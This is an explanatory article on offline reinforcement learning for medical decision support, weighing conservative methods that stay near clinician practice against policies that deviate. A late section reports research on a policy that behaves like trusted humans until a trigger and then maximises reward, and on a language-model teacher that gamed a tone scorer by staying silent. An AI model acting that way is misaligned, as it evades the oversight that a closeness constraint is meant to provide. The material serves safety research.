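# Reinforcement learning for safety-critical decision support: staying close to human practice or deviating from it

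## How a learned policy gives advice, and what it means to deviate

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to make a series of decisions from their results. The program learns a policy, which is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every situation. A program can carry out its own actions in a computer game, but a wrong action in an intensive care unit or an air traffic control room can kill people. The usual proposal for such settings is decision support, in which the policy recommends an action and a doctor or controller decides.

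A learned policy can recommend what doctors and controllers already do in a situation, or a different action that it calculates to be better. People disagree about how far it should deviate from existing practice, partly because they mean several different things by deviating.

### The parts of the problem, in a case of sepsis

Sepsis, a leading cause of death in hospitals, occurs when the body's disordered response to infection damages its organs. Blood pressure often falls, so the organs receive too little blood. As *Intelligent Reasoning Cues* describes, doctors correct this with intravenous fluids, vasopressors (drugs such as norepinephrine that raise blood pressure), or both. Excess fluid can injure the organs, so a dose that helps in the first hours may do harm days later.

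Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, turned this into a reinforcement learning problem with the records of 19,275 patients from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive care stays. Their set-up has these parts:

- The state, s, is what the program has to go on when a decision falls due: here 47 features such as age, vital signs and laboratory results, summarised every four hours.
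- The action, a, is one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor. Each treatment has five levels, the lowest being none and the other four being quartiles of the doses that physicians gave.
- The reward, r, is a number that scores the outcome. It stays at zero until the last step, when it is positive if the patient survived and negative if the patient died (+100 and −100 in their calculations).
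- The policy, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

Researchers still use much the same setup. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026) uses the same five-by-five grid of doses, while *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lets the doses vary continuously and adds the concentration of oxygen the patient breathes.

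The choice of states and actions affects the advice. When Gottesman and colleagues let a program decide only on intubation (putting in a breathing tube), it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did. The excess disappeared when the program could also choose fluids and vasopressors. In another experiment, they sorted patients into 100 groups with similar measurements and learned a policy, then repeated the process from four other random starting points for the sorting. The four later policies agreed with the first on only about 26% of treatment choices. Some apparent disagreement between a policy and doctors may therefore come from how the problem was set up.

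Because the reward arrives only at the end, a single four-hour decision has no score of its own. The value Q(s,a) supplies one. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the total future reward to expect from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ · E[Q(s′,a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the action the policy gives in that state, and E is an average over possible outcomes. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less.

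With these values in hand, improving a policy is simple arithmetic. Take some invented numbers. In a certain state doctors give more fluid to 70% of patients and start a vasopressor in the other 30%. The value of more fluid is 40 and the value of the vasopressor is 46. Present practice is then worth 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 46 = 41.8 in that state, whereas starting the vasopressor now, and afterwards doing as the doctors do, is worth 46. The improved policy takes the highest-valued action in every state:

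new π(s) = the action a with the largest Q(s,a)

The program then works out the values of this new policy and repeats the step. Levine and colleagues explain that if the values are exact, the policy never gets worse from one round to the next, and the process ends at the best possible policy. This guarantee doesn't hold when the values are estimated from a limited set of records. If the true value of the vasopressor in the example is 36, the same step makes treatment worse. The risk grows with the number of available actions, since the largest of 25 estimates is quite likely to be an overestimate.

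### Learning without trial and error

In standard reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying an action, observing the result and adjusting. Levine and colleagues consider it difficult to treat a patient with even a fully trained policy, and out of the question to use a partly trained one. Similarly, a program cannot learn how far apart to keep aircraft by sending real ones too close together.

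One substitute is offline reinforcement learning, in which the algorithm learns from a fixed set of records and cannot collect more. Each record contains a state, the action someone took, the reward and the next state. Levine and colleagues describe the task as answering "what if" questions, because a policy that improves on the people in the records must sometimes act differently from them. Where doctors treated similar patients differently, the records provide part of the answer. Elsewhere the algorithm has to extrapolate, and the results are sometimes absurd. Gottesman and colleagues found that their learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Most of these patients had received aggressive treatment, and many had died. The records had no comparable patients who went untreated, so the algorithm rated the untried option above treatments with known bad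 results.

The other substitute is a simulator, in which mistakes harm no one. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes how researchers can use hospital records to build a model of how patients respond, then let the program practise on it. The sepsis environment in *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* is a model of this kind, built from MIMIC-III. Such a simulator has the same gaps as the records, so its response to a dose that no doctor gave is also a guess. Aircraft are easier to simulate than septic patients, because engineers understand the physics of flight far better than anyone understands the course of sepsis.

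### Human practice is a spread of actions

Doctors do not all treat sepsis the same way. *Heterogeneity in Responding to Clinical Vignettes Depicting Sepsis* presented the same written cases to different clinicians. Fewer than 40% started antibiotics at the outset, and a substantial number recommended no fluid even in the initial stages. A survey of Danish emergency departments, *Fluid management of emergency department patients with sepsis*, also found considerable variation in the volumes that doctors and nurses chose for the same scenarios. Clinicians may answer differently on paper than they would act with a real patient, but because they all face an identical case, sicker patients cannot explain the differences, as they could in hospital records.

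Human practice is therefore best written as a set of probabilities, b(a|s), known as the behaviour policy, which gives the share of occasions on which skilled people take action a in state s. This policy has to be estimated, and the estimate may be rough. In *Modeling of Usual Care*, Prasad, Reisner and colleagues (2022) used data from 589 septic patients with low blood pressure in one emergency department to model when doctors start a vasopressor. Six variables, including blood pressure, breathing rate and the fluid already given, were enough to produce a fair model. When comparing a patient who went on to receive the drug for more than a day with one who never received it, the model gave the first a higher probability about 78% of the time. That figure is based on 37 patients whose data were not used to fit the model, and its confidence interval is 58% to 99%.

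Prasad and colleagues also point out that experts disagree about what usual care is. The CLOVERS investigators, who ran a large American trial of early vasopressors, took generous fluids to be the usual treatment, but critics said they were not. Any measurement of how far a policy deviates from usual care is therefore open to the same disagreement.

### What advice can deviate from

The decision to give steroids in septic shock shows how advice can deviate from human practice in one sense but not in another. Soni, Minturn and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Corticosteroid Prescribing Practices for Patients With Septic Shock*, studied 5,322 patients with septic shock, which is sepsis severe enough to require vasopressors, in 26 intensive care units. Of these, 24.3% received the steroid hydrocortisone within two days of starting a vasopressor. Among physicians who had treated at least ten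 such patients, the share ranged from 2.9% to 83.3%. Small caseloads widen that range, but differences of habit remained after adjustment for patient and physician characteristics, with the individual physician accounting for 10.1% of the variation and the unit for 16.5%.

Suppose a policy recommends early hydrocortisone for one of these patients. This deviates from average practice, because about three in four patients did not receive it. Depending on which doctor is on duty, it may match that doctor's usual practice or nearly reverse it. It agrees with the guidelines that Soni and colleagues cite, which suggest steroids in septic shock but leave room for judgement. If enough of the 1,294 patients who received the drug resembled this one, the recommendation is also well within the support of the data, which means the set of actions that people took often enough in a given situation to learn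 from.

The guidance on fluids is similar. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest giving patients whose organs are short of blood at least 30 millilitres of fluid per kilogram of body weight in the first three hours, or 2.1 litres for someone weighing 70 kilograms. If the shortage persists after that, they accept either a liberal or a restrictive approach. From the fourth hour on, a policy could therefore recommend far less fluid than most doctors give and still follow the guidelines. In the first three hours the same advice would go against them, although the society rates the certainty of the evidence as low and asks doctors to consider the individual patient. In American hospitals, a national quality measure named SEP-1 also requires 30 millilitres per kilogram within three hours unless the physician documents a specific reason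 for giving less, according to *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation*.

Advice can be checked against past cases only if the data include enough similar patients who received the recommended action, which can be true even when the action is unusual. Whether a doctor finds the advice strange depends more on that doctor's own habits than on the national average.

### Putting a number on deviation

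The simplest measure is the disagreement rate, the share of recorded decisions on which the policy's action differs from the one that the human took:

disagreement = (decisions where the two actions differ) ÷ (all decisions)

The disagreement rate is easy to read but rather crude. It counts a recommendation one dose level away from the doctor's the same as one at the opposite end of the scale. It also counts ordinary human variation as deviation. If doctors split 70 to 30 between two actions, a policy that copied them perfectly by drawing at random in the same proportions would match the recorded action only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), giving a disagreement rate of 42%.

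Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the probabilities instead:

KL(π‖b) = Σ π(a|s) · ln[π(a|s) ÷ b(a|s)], summed over the actions and then averaged over states

The divergence is zero when the policy and human practice have the same probabilities. For a policy that always recommends a single action, it equals −ln b(a|s), which depends on how rare that action is among humans. Recommending what 70% of doctors do gives a divergence of 0.36, recommending what 30% do gives 1.20, and recommending what 1% do gives 4.61. If no doctor ever takes the action, the divergence is infinite. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (Weisenthal, 2025) defines pure imitation as the policy with the smallest such divergence from the people it copies.

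The two measures can rank policies in opposite orders. Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, compared a standard offline method on sepsis records with a version that subtracts a penalty for unfamiliar combinations of state and action. The standard method matched clinicians on 68.68% of decisions and the penalised one on 64.16%, so the standard method looks closer to practice, but its divergence was also larger, at 0.0057 against 0.0052. Wanjari gives no margin of error for the sepsis figures, and a gap in divergence this small may be noise. Still, a claim that a policy "stays close to clinicians" means little unless the reader knows which measure it is based on.

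Neither number shows the direction of a deviation, which a doctor would want to know first. In *Smart Imitator*, the learned sepsis policies followed the clinicians' general pattern of treating sicker patients more heavily, but consistently recommended more vasopressor than the clinicians gave.

### Advice is not control

If a policy controlled the infusion pumps directly, the result for patients would depend on the policy alone. With decision support it depends also on what the doctor does with the advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, express this with one extra number, the adherence θ, which is the probability that the person carries out what the policy recommends:

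policy in effect = θ × recommended policy + (1 − θ) × usual practice

In the earlier example, doctors start a vasopressor for 30% of patients in a given state. If the policy recommends it for all of them and θ is 0.6, then 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 30% = 72% of patients receive it. This mixture, which nobody designed, determines the outcome.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet construct cases in which the mixture performs better than both of the policies it combines, and others in which it performs worse than both. They also show that even rare refusals can make the result arbitrarily bad, because decisions in a series depend on one another. For example, a policy might recommend holding back fluid now and starting a vasopressor at the next decision. A doctor who accepts the first recommendation and rejects the second leaves the patient with neither treatment, which is worse than the full plan and probably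 worse than ordinary care. The basic model's weakest assumption is that θ is the same in every state, since a doctor may well refuse odd-looking advice more often than familiar advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet consider varying adherence as an extension.

### The positions

Weisenthal gives a formula in which the main disagreement comes down to one number. Choose the policy that maximises

expected benefit to the patient − λ × distance from human practice

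A very large λ gives imitation, and λ = 0 gives a policy free to go wherever the estimated benefit leads.

People who want a large λ think advice should stay close to human practice. Doctors respond to things that the records leave out, and estimated values are least reliable for actions that people have rarely taken, so a large estimated gain from an unusual action is as likely to be an error as a real improvement. Many offline learning methods therefore penalise or bar actions that the data barely cover.

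People who want a small λ argue that a policy trained to imitate clinicians also learns their mistakes. Weisenthal gives the example of a medical community that does not know how to treat a certain disease. A policy that imitates its members reproduces their ignorance, because the imitation objective does not include the patient's outcome. On this view, the reason to learn from outcomes is to find treatments better than the customary ones. The developers of the AI Clinician, a policy for giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis, had this aim. Weisenthal argues that imitation alone cannot solve the treatment problem, but also grants that diverging from standard practice can cause trouble, and knows of no easy way to set λ.

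Grand-Clément and Pauphilet take a third position. They would choose the advice that gives the best result when the person accepts some recommendations and falls back on habit for the rest. The best advice for a doctor who follows 60% of recommendations may differ from the best advice for one who follows them all, and it need not be a compromise between the ideal treatment and the customary one. MAHALO, a European research project, has asked a related question in air traffic control. Should a tool that detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft propose the solution the controller would have chosen anyway, make its workings plain enough for the controller to accept a different one, or do both?

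## The case for staying close to human practice

The case for keeping advice close to human practice is mainly statistical. The highest of many estimated values is likely to be an overestimate, and the largest overestimates occur for actions that doctors seldom take, because these have the fewest records. Staying close is also safer when doctors avoid a treatment because of harms that the reward leaves out, since a policy that seldom departs from their practice will seldom cause those harms. Operators may also accept familiar advice more readily.

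### How rare actions come to look best

Suppose doctors have treated similar patients in twelve ways, each with a true survival rate of 70%. Two of the treatments are common, with 1,000 recorded patients each, and the other ten are rare, with 10 each. A program that estimates survival from these records will go wrong because 10 patients are too few for a reliable estimate.

1. The estimate for a common treatment will nearly always fall within four percentage points of 70%. For a rare treatment, chance alone produces nine or ten survivors out of ten about 15% of the time.
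2. Because there are ten rare treatments, the probability that at least one of them has an estimated survival rate of 90% or more is about 80%.
3. The program recommends the treatment with the highest estimate, which will almost always be a rare one. The estimated gain is often 20 points or more, and the real gain is zero.
4. The error then spreads to earlier decisions. Every action that leads to this state now looks better than it is, because its value includes what comes next.

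*Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) gives a general bound on the chance error in an estimate for an action in a given state. With high probability, the error is no larger than C/√n, where n is the number of times the records contain that action in that state and C depends on how variable the results are. If two treatments have equally variable results, one with 10 records therefore has a margin of error ten times as wide as one with 1,000.

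In a simulator this error tends to correct itself, because the program tries the overrated action and gets a poor result. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, point out that a program learning from fixed records never gets that correction. They tested the effect on a simulated hopping robot. In one test, two learners used the same algorithm and the same million steps of data, but only one had chosen the actions in those data. The other did far worse in every trial. In another test, a learner given a million steps from a trained expert soon began to choose actions unlike the expert's, and its value estimates diverged. The failure may be milder in sepsis, because a doctor choosing among 25 doses has fewer unfamiliar actions available than a robot with continuous movements. But the four steps above require only that some actions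 have many more records than others.

### Leaving out rare actions

The remedies can be compared using an invented example of 1,000 recorded decisions about similar patients. Doctors gave fluid 800 times, started a vasopressor 190 times and gave neither 10 times. The estimated survival rate is 0.80 with fluid, 0.83 with a vasopressor and 0.90 with neither, but the last estimate comes from only ten patients, nine of whom lived. An unconstrained policy recommends giving neither treatment because that option has the highest estimate.

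The simplest remedy is to delete every action that doctors took in less than, say, 5% of cases. The program then has only fluid and the vasopressor to choose from, and recommends the vasopressor. The AI Clinician uses such a restriction, as Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) explain in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. But a fixed cut-off works badly where practice varies widely. If doctors chose evenly among 25 doses, each would account for 4% of cases and the rule would delete them all.

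Discrete batch-constrained Q-learning avoids this by comparing each action with the most common one. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues (2019), in *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, first train a model to estimate the behaviour policy b(a|s). The learned policy then takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) among those for which

b(a|s) ÷ (largest b in that state) > τ

With the threshold τ at 0, every action that people sometimes take is available and the method becomes ordinary Q-learning. As τ approaches 1, only the most common action remains and the method becomes imitation. Fujimoto, Conti and colleagues used 0.3. In the invented case, the ratios are 1 for fluid, 0.24 for the vasopressor and 0.0125 for neither. A threshold of 0.3 therefore leaves only fluid, while 0.2 also admits the vasopressor, which the method then chooses. The program applies the same restriction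 when it calculates the value of the next state, so the 0.90 cannot affect the values of earlier decisions.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup prove that batch-constrained learning does at least as well as the recorded behaviour from any state in the records, provided that the problem is finite and an action always has the same result. The proof doesn't cover patients, who don't all respond alike to the same dose. The 2019 comparison used nine Atari video games and 10 million recorded steps by a partly trained computer player that sometimes moved at random. The batch-constrained method beat all its rivals in every game, but in most games it only matched the same player without the random moves. Fujimoto and colleagues describe the result as closer to "robust imitation" than to true learning from records.

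A newer method for sepsis applies the same idea to a language model. In *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026), a model trained on clinicians' decisions assigns a probability to each of 25 dose combinations. It proposes several that a clinician might choose, and the method selects among them using a separate value estimate. The model writes its explanation only after the selection, so that a persuasive rationale cannot influence the treatment.

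### Copying doctors where the counts are low

A share of 1% might stand for 10 patients or 10,000. Safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping (SPIBB) uses the counts themselves. It sets a minimum number of records, N∧, and treats each state as follows:

- An action with fewer than N∧ records keeps the probability that it has in human practice.
- The rest of the probability goes to the action with the highest estimated value among those with at least N∧ records.

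In the invented case, if N∧ is 15, the probability of giving neither treatment stays at 1% and the vasopressor gets the other 99%. If N∧ is 10, giving neither treatment just qualifies, and its probability rises to 100%.

*Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) proves a guarantee for this rule. Write V(π) for the average value of the new policy and V(b) for that of human practice. Then

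probability that V(π) ≥ V(b) − ζ is at least 1 − δ

If δ is 0.05, for example, the new policy has at least a 95% chance of being no more than the margin ζ worse than human practice. The threshold has to be high enough to keep the policy safe but low enough to leave room for improvement. The original method requires the exact probability of each human decision, which is never available for doctors. *Safe Policy Improvement with an Estimated Baseline Policy* (2019) proves similar bounds for probabilities estimated from the records, in problems with a finite number of states. These proofs account for errors due to chance, but not for the possibility that the ten untreated patients were healthier in some way that the records omit.

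### Charging for deviation

Other methods leave every action open but attach a cost to the unusual ones. Conservative Q-learning does this while it is estimating the values. For each recorded decision, it chooses Q to make the following sum small:

α · [ln Σ exp Q(s,a) − Q(s, recorded action)] + ½ · [Q(s, recorded action) − target]²

The first part is the penalty, in which the sum inside the logarithm runs over all actions. It is roughly the gap between the highest value of any action in the state and the value of the doctor's action. To reduce it, the program has to lower the values of actions that have high estimated values but are scarce in the records. The second part is ordinary value learning, where the target is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Kumar and colleagues prove that if α is large enough, the estimate of the policy's value is, with high probability,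 no higher than the true value. α can be smaller when there are more records.

Their theory also gives the size of the deduction. For a single decision, and a policy that always takes action a, the method subtracts

α · (1 ÷ b(a|s) − 1)

With α = 0.001, this barely lowers fluid or the vasopressor, but it lowers the untreated option by 0.099, from 0.90 to 0.80, so the vasopressor becomes the best choice. With α = 0.01, the vasopressor falls by 0.043, to slightly below fluid, and the untreated option drops below zero.

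A Kullback-Leibler penalty leaves the values alone and acts on the policy, which maximises

Σ π(a|s) · Q(s,a) − β · KL(π‖b)

This is Weisenthal's formula from the previous section, with β in place of λ and the divergence as the measure of distance. Setting the derivative for each probability to zero, while keeping the total at one, gives the solution:

π(a|s) ∝ b(a|s) · exp(Q(s,a)/β)

The policy multiplies each action's share in human practice by a factor that grows with the action's estimated value, then rescales the results to add up to one. With β = 0.05, the probabilities of fluid, vasopressor and neither are about 0.66, 0.28 and 0.06, a moderate shift from the doctors' 0.80, 0.19 and 0.01. With β = 0.01, the factor for withholding both is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times the factor for fluid. The policy then withholds both about 98% of the time, although doctors almost never do.

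That 98% depends on ten patients, nine of whom survived. The 95% confidence interval for their survival rate runs from about 60% to 98%, so the true rate with the vasopressor could easily be lower than the rate with fluid. If one more patient had died, the estimate would have been 0.80, and the same formula with the same β would have given the untreated option 0.2% and the vasopressor 82%. The divergence doesn't protect against this, because it depends on the share of decisions and not on the number of records. The penalty would be the same if the 1% stood for 10,000 patients, although an estimate of 0.90 would then deserve serious attention.

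### A limit on hidden harm

Even an accurate value can omit something important. Suppose that leaving these patients untreated causes lasting kidney damage in 20% of them, but the reward counts only survival. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) mention quantilization (Taylor, 2016), which is related to the Kullback-Leibler penalty. Quantilization limits such harms without anyone having to identify them.

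A quantilizer ranks actions by estimated value and works down from the top until it has covered a fraction q of human practice. It then draws from that portion at random, in the same proportions as the humans. No action can therefore be more than 1/q times as likely as it was under human practice. For any hidden cost c(a) that is never negative, it follows that

expected cost under the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost under human practice

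In the invented case, doctors leave 1% of patients untreated, so their practice causes the kidney damage in 0.2% of patients. With q = 0.1, the top tenth consists of the 1% untreated and 9% on the vasopressor. The quantilizer therefore leaves 10% of patients untreated and causes damage in 2%, which is exactly the limit of ten times the human rate. The policy with β = 0.01 causes damage in almost 20%.

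The bound is reassuring only if human practice does little hidden harm. It also weakens quickly over a series of decisions. A patient treated for three days, with a decision every four hours, has 18 decisions. If the quantilizer draws separately for each one with q = 0.5, a course of treatment can become up to 2¹⁸, or about 262,000, times as likely as under doctors. Drawing whole courses of treatment at once keeps the factor at 1/q, but the records must then contain enough similar courses to rank.

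### Conservative methods in intensive care

In recent clinical studies, unconstrained learning has produced the results that this argument predicts. The benefits of conservative methods are less certain.

*Support-Constrained Offline Policy Improvement for Pediatric ECMO from Limited Clinical Data* (Golivand Darvishvand, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2026) applied a version of SPIBB to records of only 78 children on extracorporeal membrane oxygenation, in which a machine takes over the work of the heart or lungs. Every hour, the policy could recommend an increase, a decrease or no change for each of four controls, such as blood flow through the circuit. The program sorted patients' conditions into 100 groups and counted how often clinicians had taken each action in each group. The reward combined stable measurements with freedom from brain injury, and the first abnormal neurological assessment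 subtracted 5 points.

| Policy | Estimated value (higher is better) | Disagreement with clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | −0.18 | 68% |
| At least 5 records per action | −3.04 | 20% |
| At least 10 records per action | −3.56 | 11% |
| At least 15 records per action | −3.56 | 9% |
| Imitation | −4.32 | 6% |

The constrained policies lie between the two extremes on both measures. No child received the recommended care, so the values are estimates from models fitted to the same records. The unconstrained policy's high value could therefore be another result of overestimation, and the gain of 1.28 points over imitation is also unproven. The disagreement rates are low partly because clinicians leave the controls unchanged in most hours, so a policy that mostly recommends no change will often agree with them. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues say that the method needs testing at other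 hospitals and review by clinicians before anyone uses it on patients.

Mechanical ventilation has a larger range of actions. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Safety in Automated Mechanical Ventilation through Offline Reinforcement Learning*, considered five ventilator settings with 13,440 possible combinations. Their records cover 11,585 patients and about 497,000 two-hour periods, an average of 37 periods per combination before accounting for the patient's condition. Rounding continuous settings into steps also prevents a policy from recommending values between them. Yousuf, Li and colleagues (2025), in *IntelliLung*, adapted two offline methods to handle continuous and stepped settings together.

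Yu and colleagues compared an unconstrained method with three conservative ones. On unfamiliar cases, the unconstrained method estimated values above the highest possible total reward, while the conservative methods' estimates stayed below it. The researchers then ran the policies on 98 digital twins, computer models of the heart and lungs of patients with respiratory failure. The unconstrained method kept blood oxygen, carbon dioxide and airway pressure all within safe limits in 22.4% of cases, compared with 43.9% for the clinicians' policy.

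When the researchers estimated value from past records, plain conservative Q-learning scored 0.79 and the clinicians scored 0.46. On the twins it met the safety limits in only 34.7% of cases, so it was less safe there than ordinary care despite its conservative penalty and good score on past records. Yu and colleagues' own variant, which raises the penalty where the model is uncertain, reached 48.0%, and its settings were closer to the clinicians' than those of any other method. It met the limits in about four more simulated patients out of 98 than the clinicians did, and the twins are only a model of how patients respond.

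A program can also point out rare actions and leave the decision about them to the doctor. In Liu, Greenstein and colleagues (2021), *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis*, the display marks each range of doses as acceptable, inferior or absent from the records. The researchers obtained margins of error by recalculating the values from repeated random samples of the data. With 99% confidence, the program rated 69.9% of the clinicians' recorded actions as inferior to its own choice. However, Liu and colleagues found a bias against intensive treatment, like the one Gottesman and colleagues reported, and attributed it to sicker patients receiving more treatment and dying more often. Margins of error based on resampling do not account for that bias, however many records there are. Staying close to practice limits how far the bias can move the advice,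 although the estimates remain biased.

### Inherited errors and the choice of strength

Weisenthal's objection that imitation reproduces doctors' mistakes applies to lung-protective ventilation, which uses small breaths and limited pressure to avoid injuring the lungs. Guidelines recommend it, but Yu and colleagues cite a study in which only about 37–42% of patients received it. A policy that imitates doctors' most common choice would withhold it.

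The other conservative methods can correct an error of this kind. If 40% of patients received protective settings and 60% received one alternative, the ratio between them is 0.67, well above the 0.3 threshold in batch-constrained learning. Both options would also have ample records for SPIBB. Always recommending the protective settings would produce a Kullback-Leibler divergence of only 0.92. Conservative methods have far more difficulty with an error that nearly everyone makes. A good treatment that doctors neglect and a dangerous one that they rightly avoid may both have ten records, and no method can tell them apart by counts alone.

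SPIBB can preserve a rare mistake. If doctors give a harmful dose 1% of the time and the count is below the threshold, the policy keeps giving it at that rate. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) describes a variant in which the probability of a rare action can fall but cannot rise, so the policy can drop a dose that looks harmful. The variant performs better in experiments, but the safety proof applies to the original.

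The quality of the records matters for conservative Q-learning too. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that, on two simulated walking tasks, the method performed worse as the data contained more random and less expert behaviour. Intensive care records also mix decisions of different quality, since some doctors are better than others, though none act at random. A penalty based on how often an action appears in the records favours whichever group made more of the decisions.

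The developer also has to choose how strong to make the constraint, and in the invented case, changing any one of the settings τ, N∧, α or β was enough to change the recommendation. A developer with a simulator can try several settings and keep the best. With only hospital records, the developer has to compare settings using estimates such as importance sampling, which reweights past cases to resemble the new policy and has its own weaknesses. Theory is of limited help because the α that guarantees a cautious estimate in conservative Q-learning depends on the variability of outcomes, which nobody knows exactly for sepsis patients.

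Errors are possible in both directions. Levine and colleagues note that conservative Q-learning tends to underestimate values too much, which makes the policy more cautious than the data justify. In the Atari comparison, a method based on a Kullback-Leibler penalty often performed well at first and then failed as its value estimates collapsed. Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that it was sensitive to its settings or to the task. For the children on ECMO, raising the threshold from 5 records to 10 roughly halved the disagreement with clinicians but lowered the estimated value by 0.52 points. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how far one trusts the estimate, which has to be judged from other evidence.

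### When closeness to an imitator fails to protect

All these methods measure distance from a learned model of human practice, because nobody has direct access to the real probabilities of human actions. Cohen and colleagues argue that relying on a learned model can defeat the purpose of a Kullback-Leibler penalty. They are concerned with powerful reinforcement learning systems in general, and particularly with language models, whose developers use the penalty widely.

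A careful imitator's predictions are uncertain in situations missing from its training data, so it gives some probability to actions that doctors would never take. An optimising policy can then favour those actions and remain close to the imitator, even though its divergence from the real doctors may be infinite.

The children's ECMO policy contains a small example of such an imitator. To avoid zeros, the program adds 0.001 to every count. In a group with 100 recorded decisions, an action that no clinician took therefore gets a probability of about 0.00001. Golivand Darvishvand and colleagues did not use a Kullback-Leibler penalty, but if they had, the divergence for recommending this action would have been about 11.5. With β = 0.01, the penalty would have been about 0.115, so an estimated advantage of 0.12 would have outweighed it.

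Cohen and colleagues prove a more general result about an ideal imitator that considers every rule a computer could follow and gives more weight to simpler rules. One such rule is to behave as the trusted humans do until some event first happens, then maximise the reward. Past records cannot rule this out, because the event has never happened. The imitator must therefore give the rule some probability, and a policy that follows it incurs only a modest penalty. The penalty depends mainly on how simply the reward and the event can be described, and more training data do not increase it by themselves. Some simple events will occur as the data grow, but the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur rises extremely slowly.

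They looked for the same pattern in an experiment with the language model Mixtral. One copy of the model played a student, and another played a teacher. They trained the teacher with reinforcement learning, rewarding it more when an automatic scorer rated the student's replies as more positive in tone. They capped the teacher's total divergence from the original model at 10 or 20 per conversation. With the cap at 20, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then also gave empty replies, which the scorer rated as neutral, a better result than the teacher could reliably get by talking. Most of the divergence came at the start, and staying silent after that added very little. Another language model compared transcripts and rated the original teacher better than the trained one about 85% of the time at the lower cap and 89% at the higher one.

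The experiment was small, with seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded. They acknowledge that current systems are too weak to show the full failure their theory describes, and that their ideal imitator is unrealistic. The experiment still shows that a lasting change in behaviour can go unnoticed under a total budget. For a patient with 18 decisions, a limit of 0.5 per decision adds up to 9 over the stay, which is enough to allow a few recommendations that doctors would almost never make.

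Defenders of closeness reply that a policy choosing among 25 doses has far fewer options than one that can write any text. They also argue that the failure comes from the probabilities an imitator assigns where it has no data, and that a developer can refuse to rely on these. Under a count threshold, an action that no clinician took has no records, so its probability cannot increase, whatever its estimated value. This second reply is weaker if patients are grouped broadly, because a new kind of patient may be counted with familiar ones.

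Cohen and colleagues themselves recommend keeping the divergence and changing the model that imitates human practice. They show that total variation, another common measure of distance, behaves worse. Under a limit on total variation, only the actions with the highest estimated value gain probability, even if the model of human practice is perfect. A limit on the disagreement rate has a similar weakness. A policy that may differ from doctors on 5% of decisions can use the whole 5% on a treatment that no doctor gives. A limit on the divergence from actual practice would rule out this policy, because its divergence would be infinite.

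Their proposed imitator is pessimistic. It keeps a set of plausible models of the trusted humans and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If the true model is in the set, no action gets more probability than the humans give it, so a policy that is close to this imitator is at least as close to the humans. The probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks for help. In theory these requests become rare over time. Nobody yet has a practical way to compute the imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

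Reinforcement learning systems can defer to a human more easily in decision support than in most other uses, because a doctor or controller is already there to decide. The system can give no recommendation when its models of human practice disagree. This would happen mostly in unfamiliar cases, where the records provide the least evidence for any advice, though these may also be the cases where the doctor most wants it.

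## The case for deviating from human practice

People who favour deviation argue that if a policy recommends what doctors already do, in the same proportions, patients get the same treatment whether or not the doctors follow it. Always recommending the most common action would make treatment more consistent, but that helps only where the majority is right. In the first section's invented example, 70% of patients received fluid, the less valuable treatment, so advising it for everyone would lower the average value from 41.8 to 40. If fluid were better by the same margin, the same advice would raise the average from 44.2 to 46. Consistent advice may also help an inexperienced doctor match better colleagues. Any larger gain has to come from recommending something the doctor would not otherwise have done.

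### The AI Clinician

The developers of the AI Clinician, published in 2018, looked for gains of this kind in the treatment of sepsis. They built the policy in these steps:

1. They took 17,083 intensive care admissions from MIMIC-III and summarised 48 variables every four hours, for up to 72 hours around the start of sepsis.
2. A clustering algorithm sorted the summaries into 750 groups with similar measurements, and each group became a state. Two more states stood for discharge and death.
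3. The actions were the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor dose.
4. The developers counted how often patients moved from one state to another after each action, and turned the counts into probabilities. They left out any transition that occurred fewer than five times.
5. A patient who was alive after 90 days earned +100 and one who had died earned −100. The discount factor was 0.99, so a reward 18 steps away kept more than 80% of its value.
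6. Starting from a random policy, the program repeated the improvement step described in the first section until the policy stopped changing, a procedure called policy iteration.

The developers produced 500 policies this way, each using a different clustering and 80% of the patients. They kept the policy whose estimated value in the remaining patients had the highest lower confidence limit. The best of 500 estimates is likely to be too high, so the test on 79,073 admissions to 128 other intensive care units is more informative.

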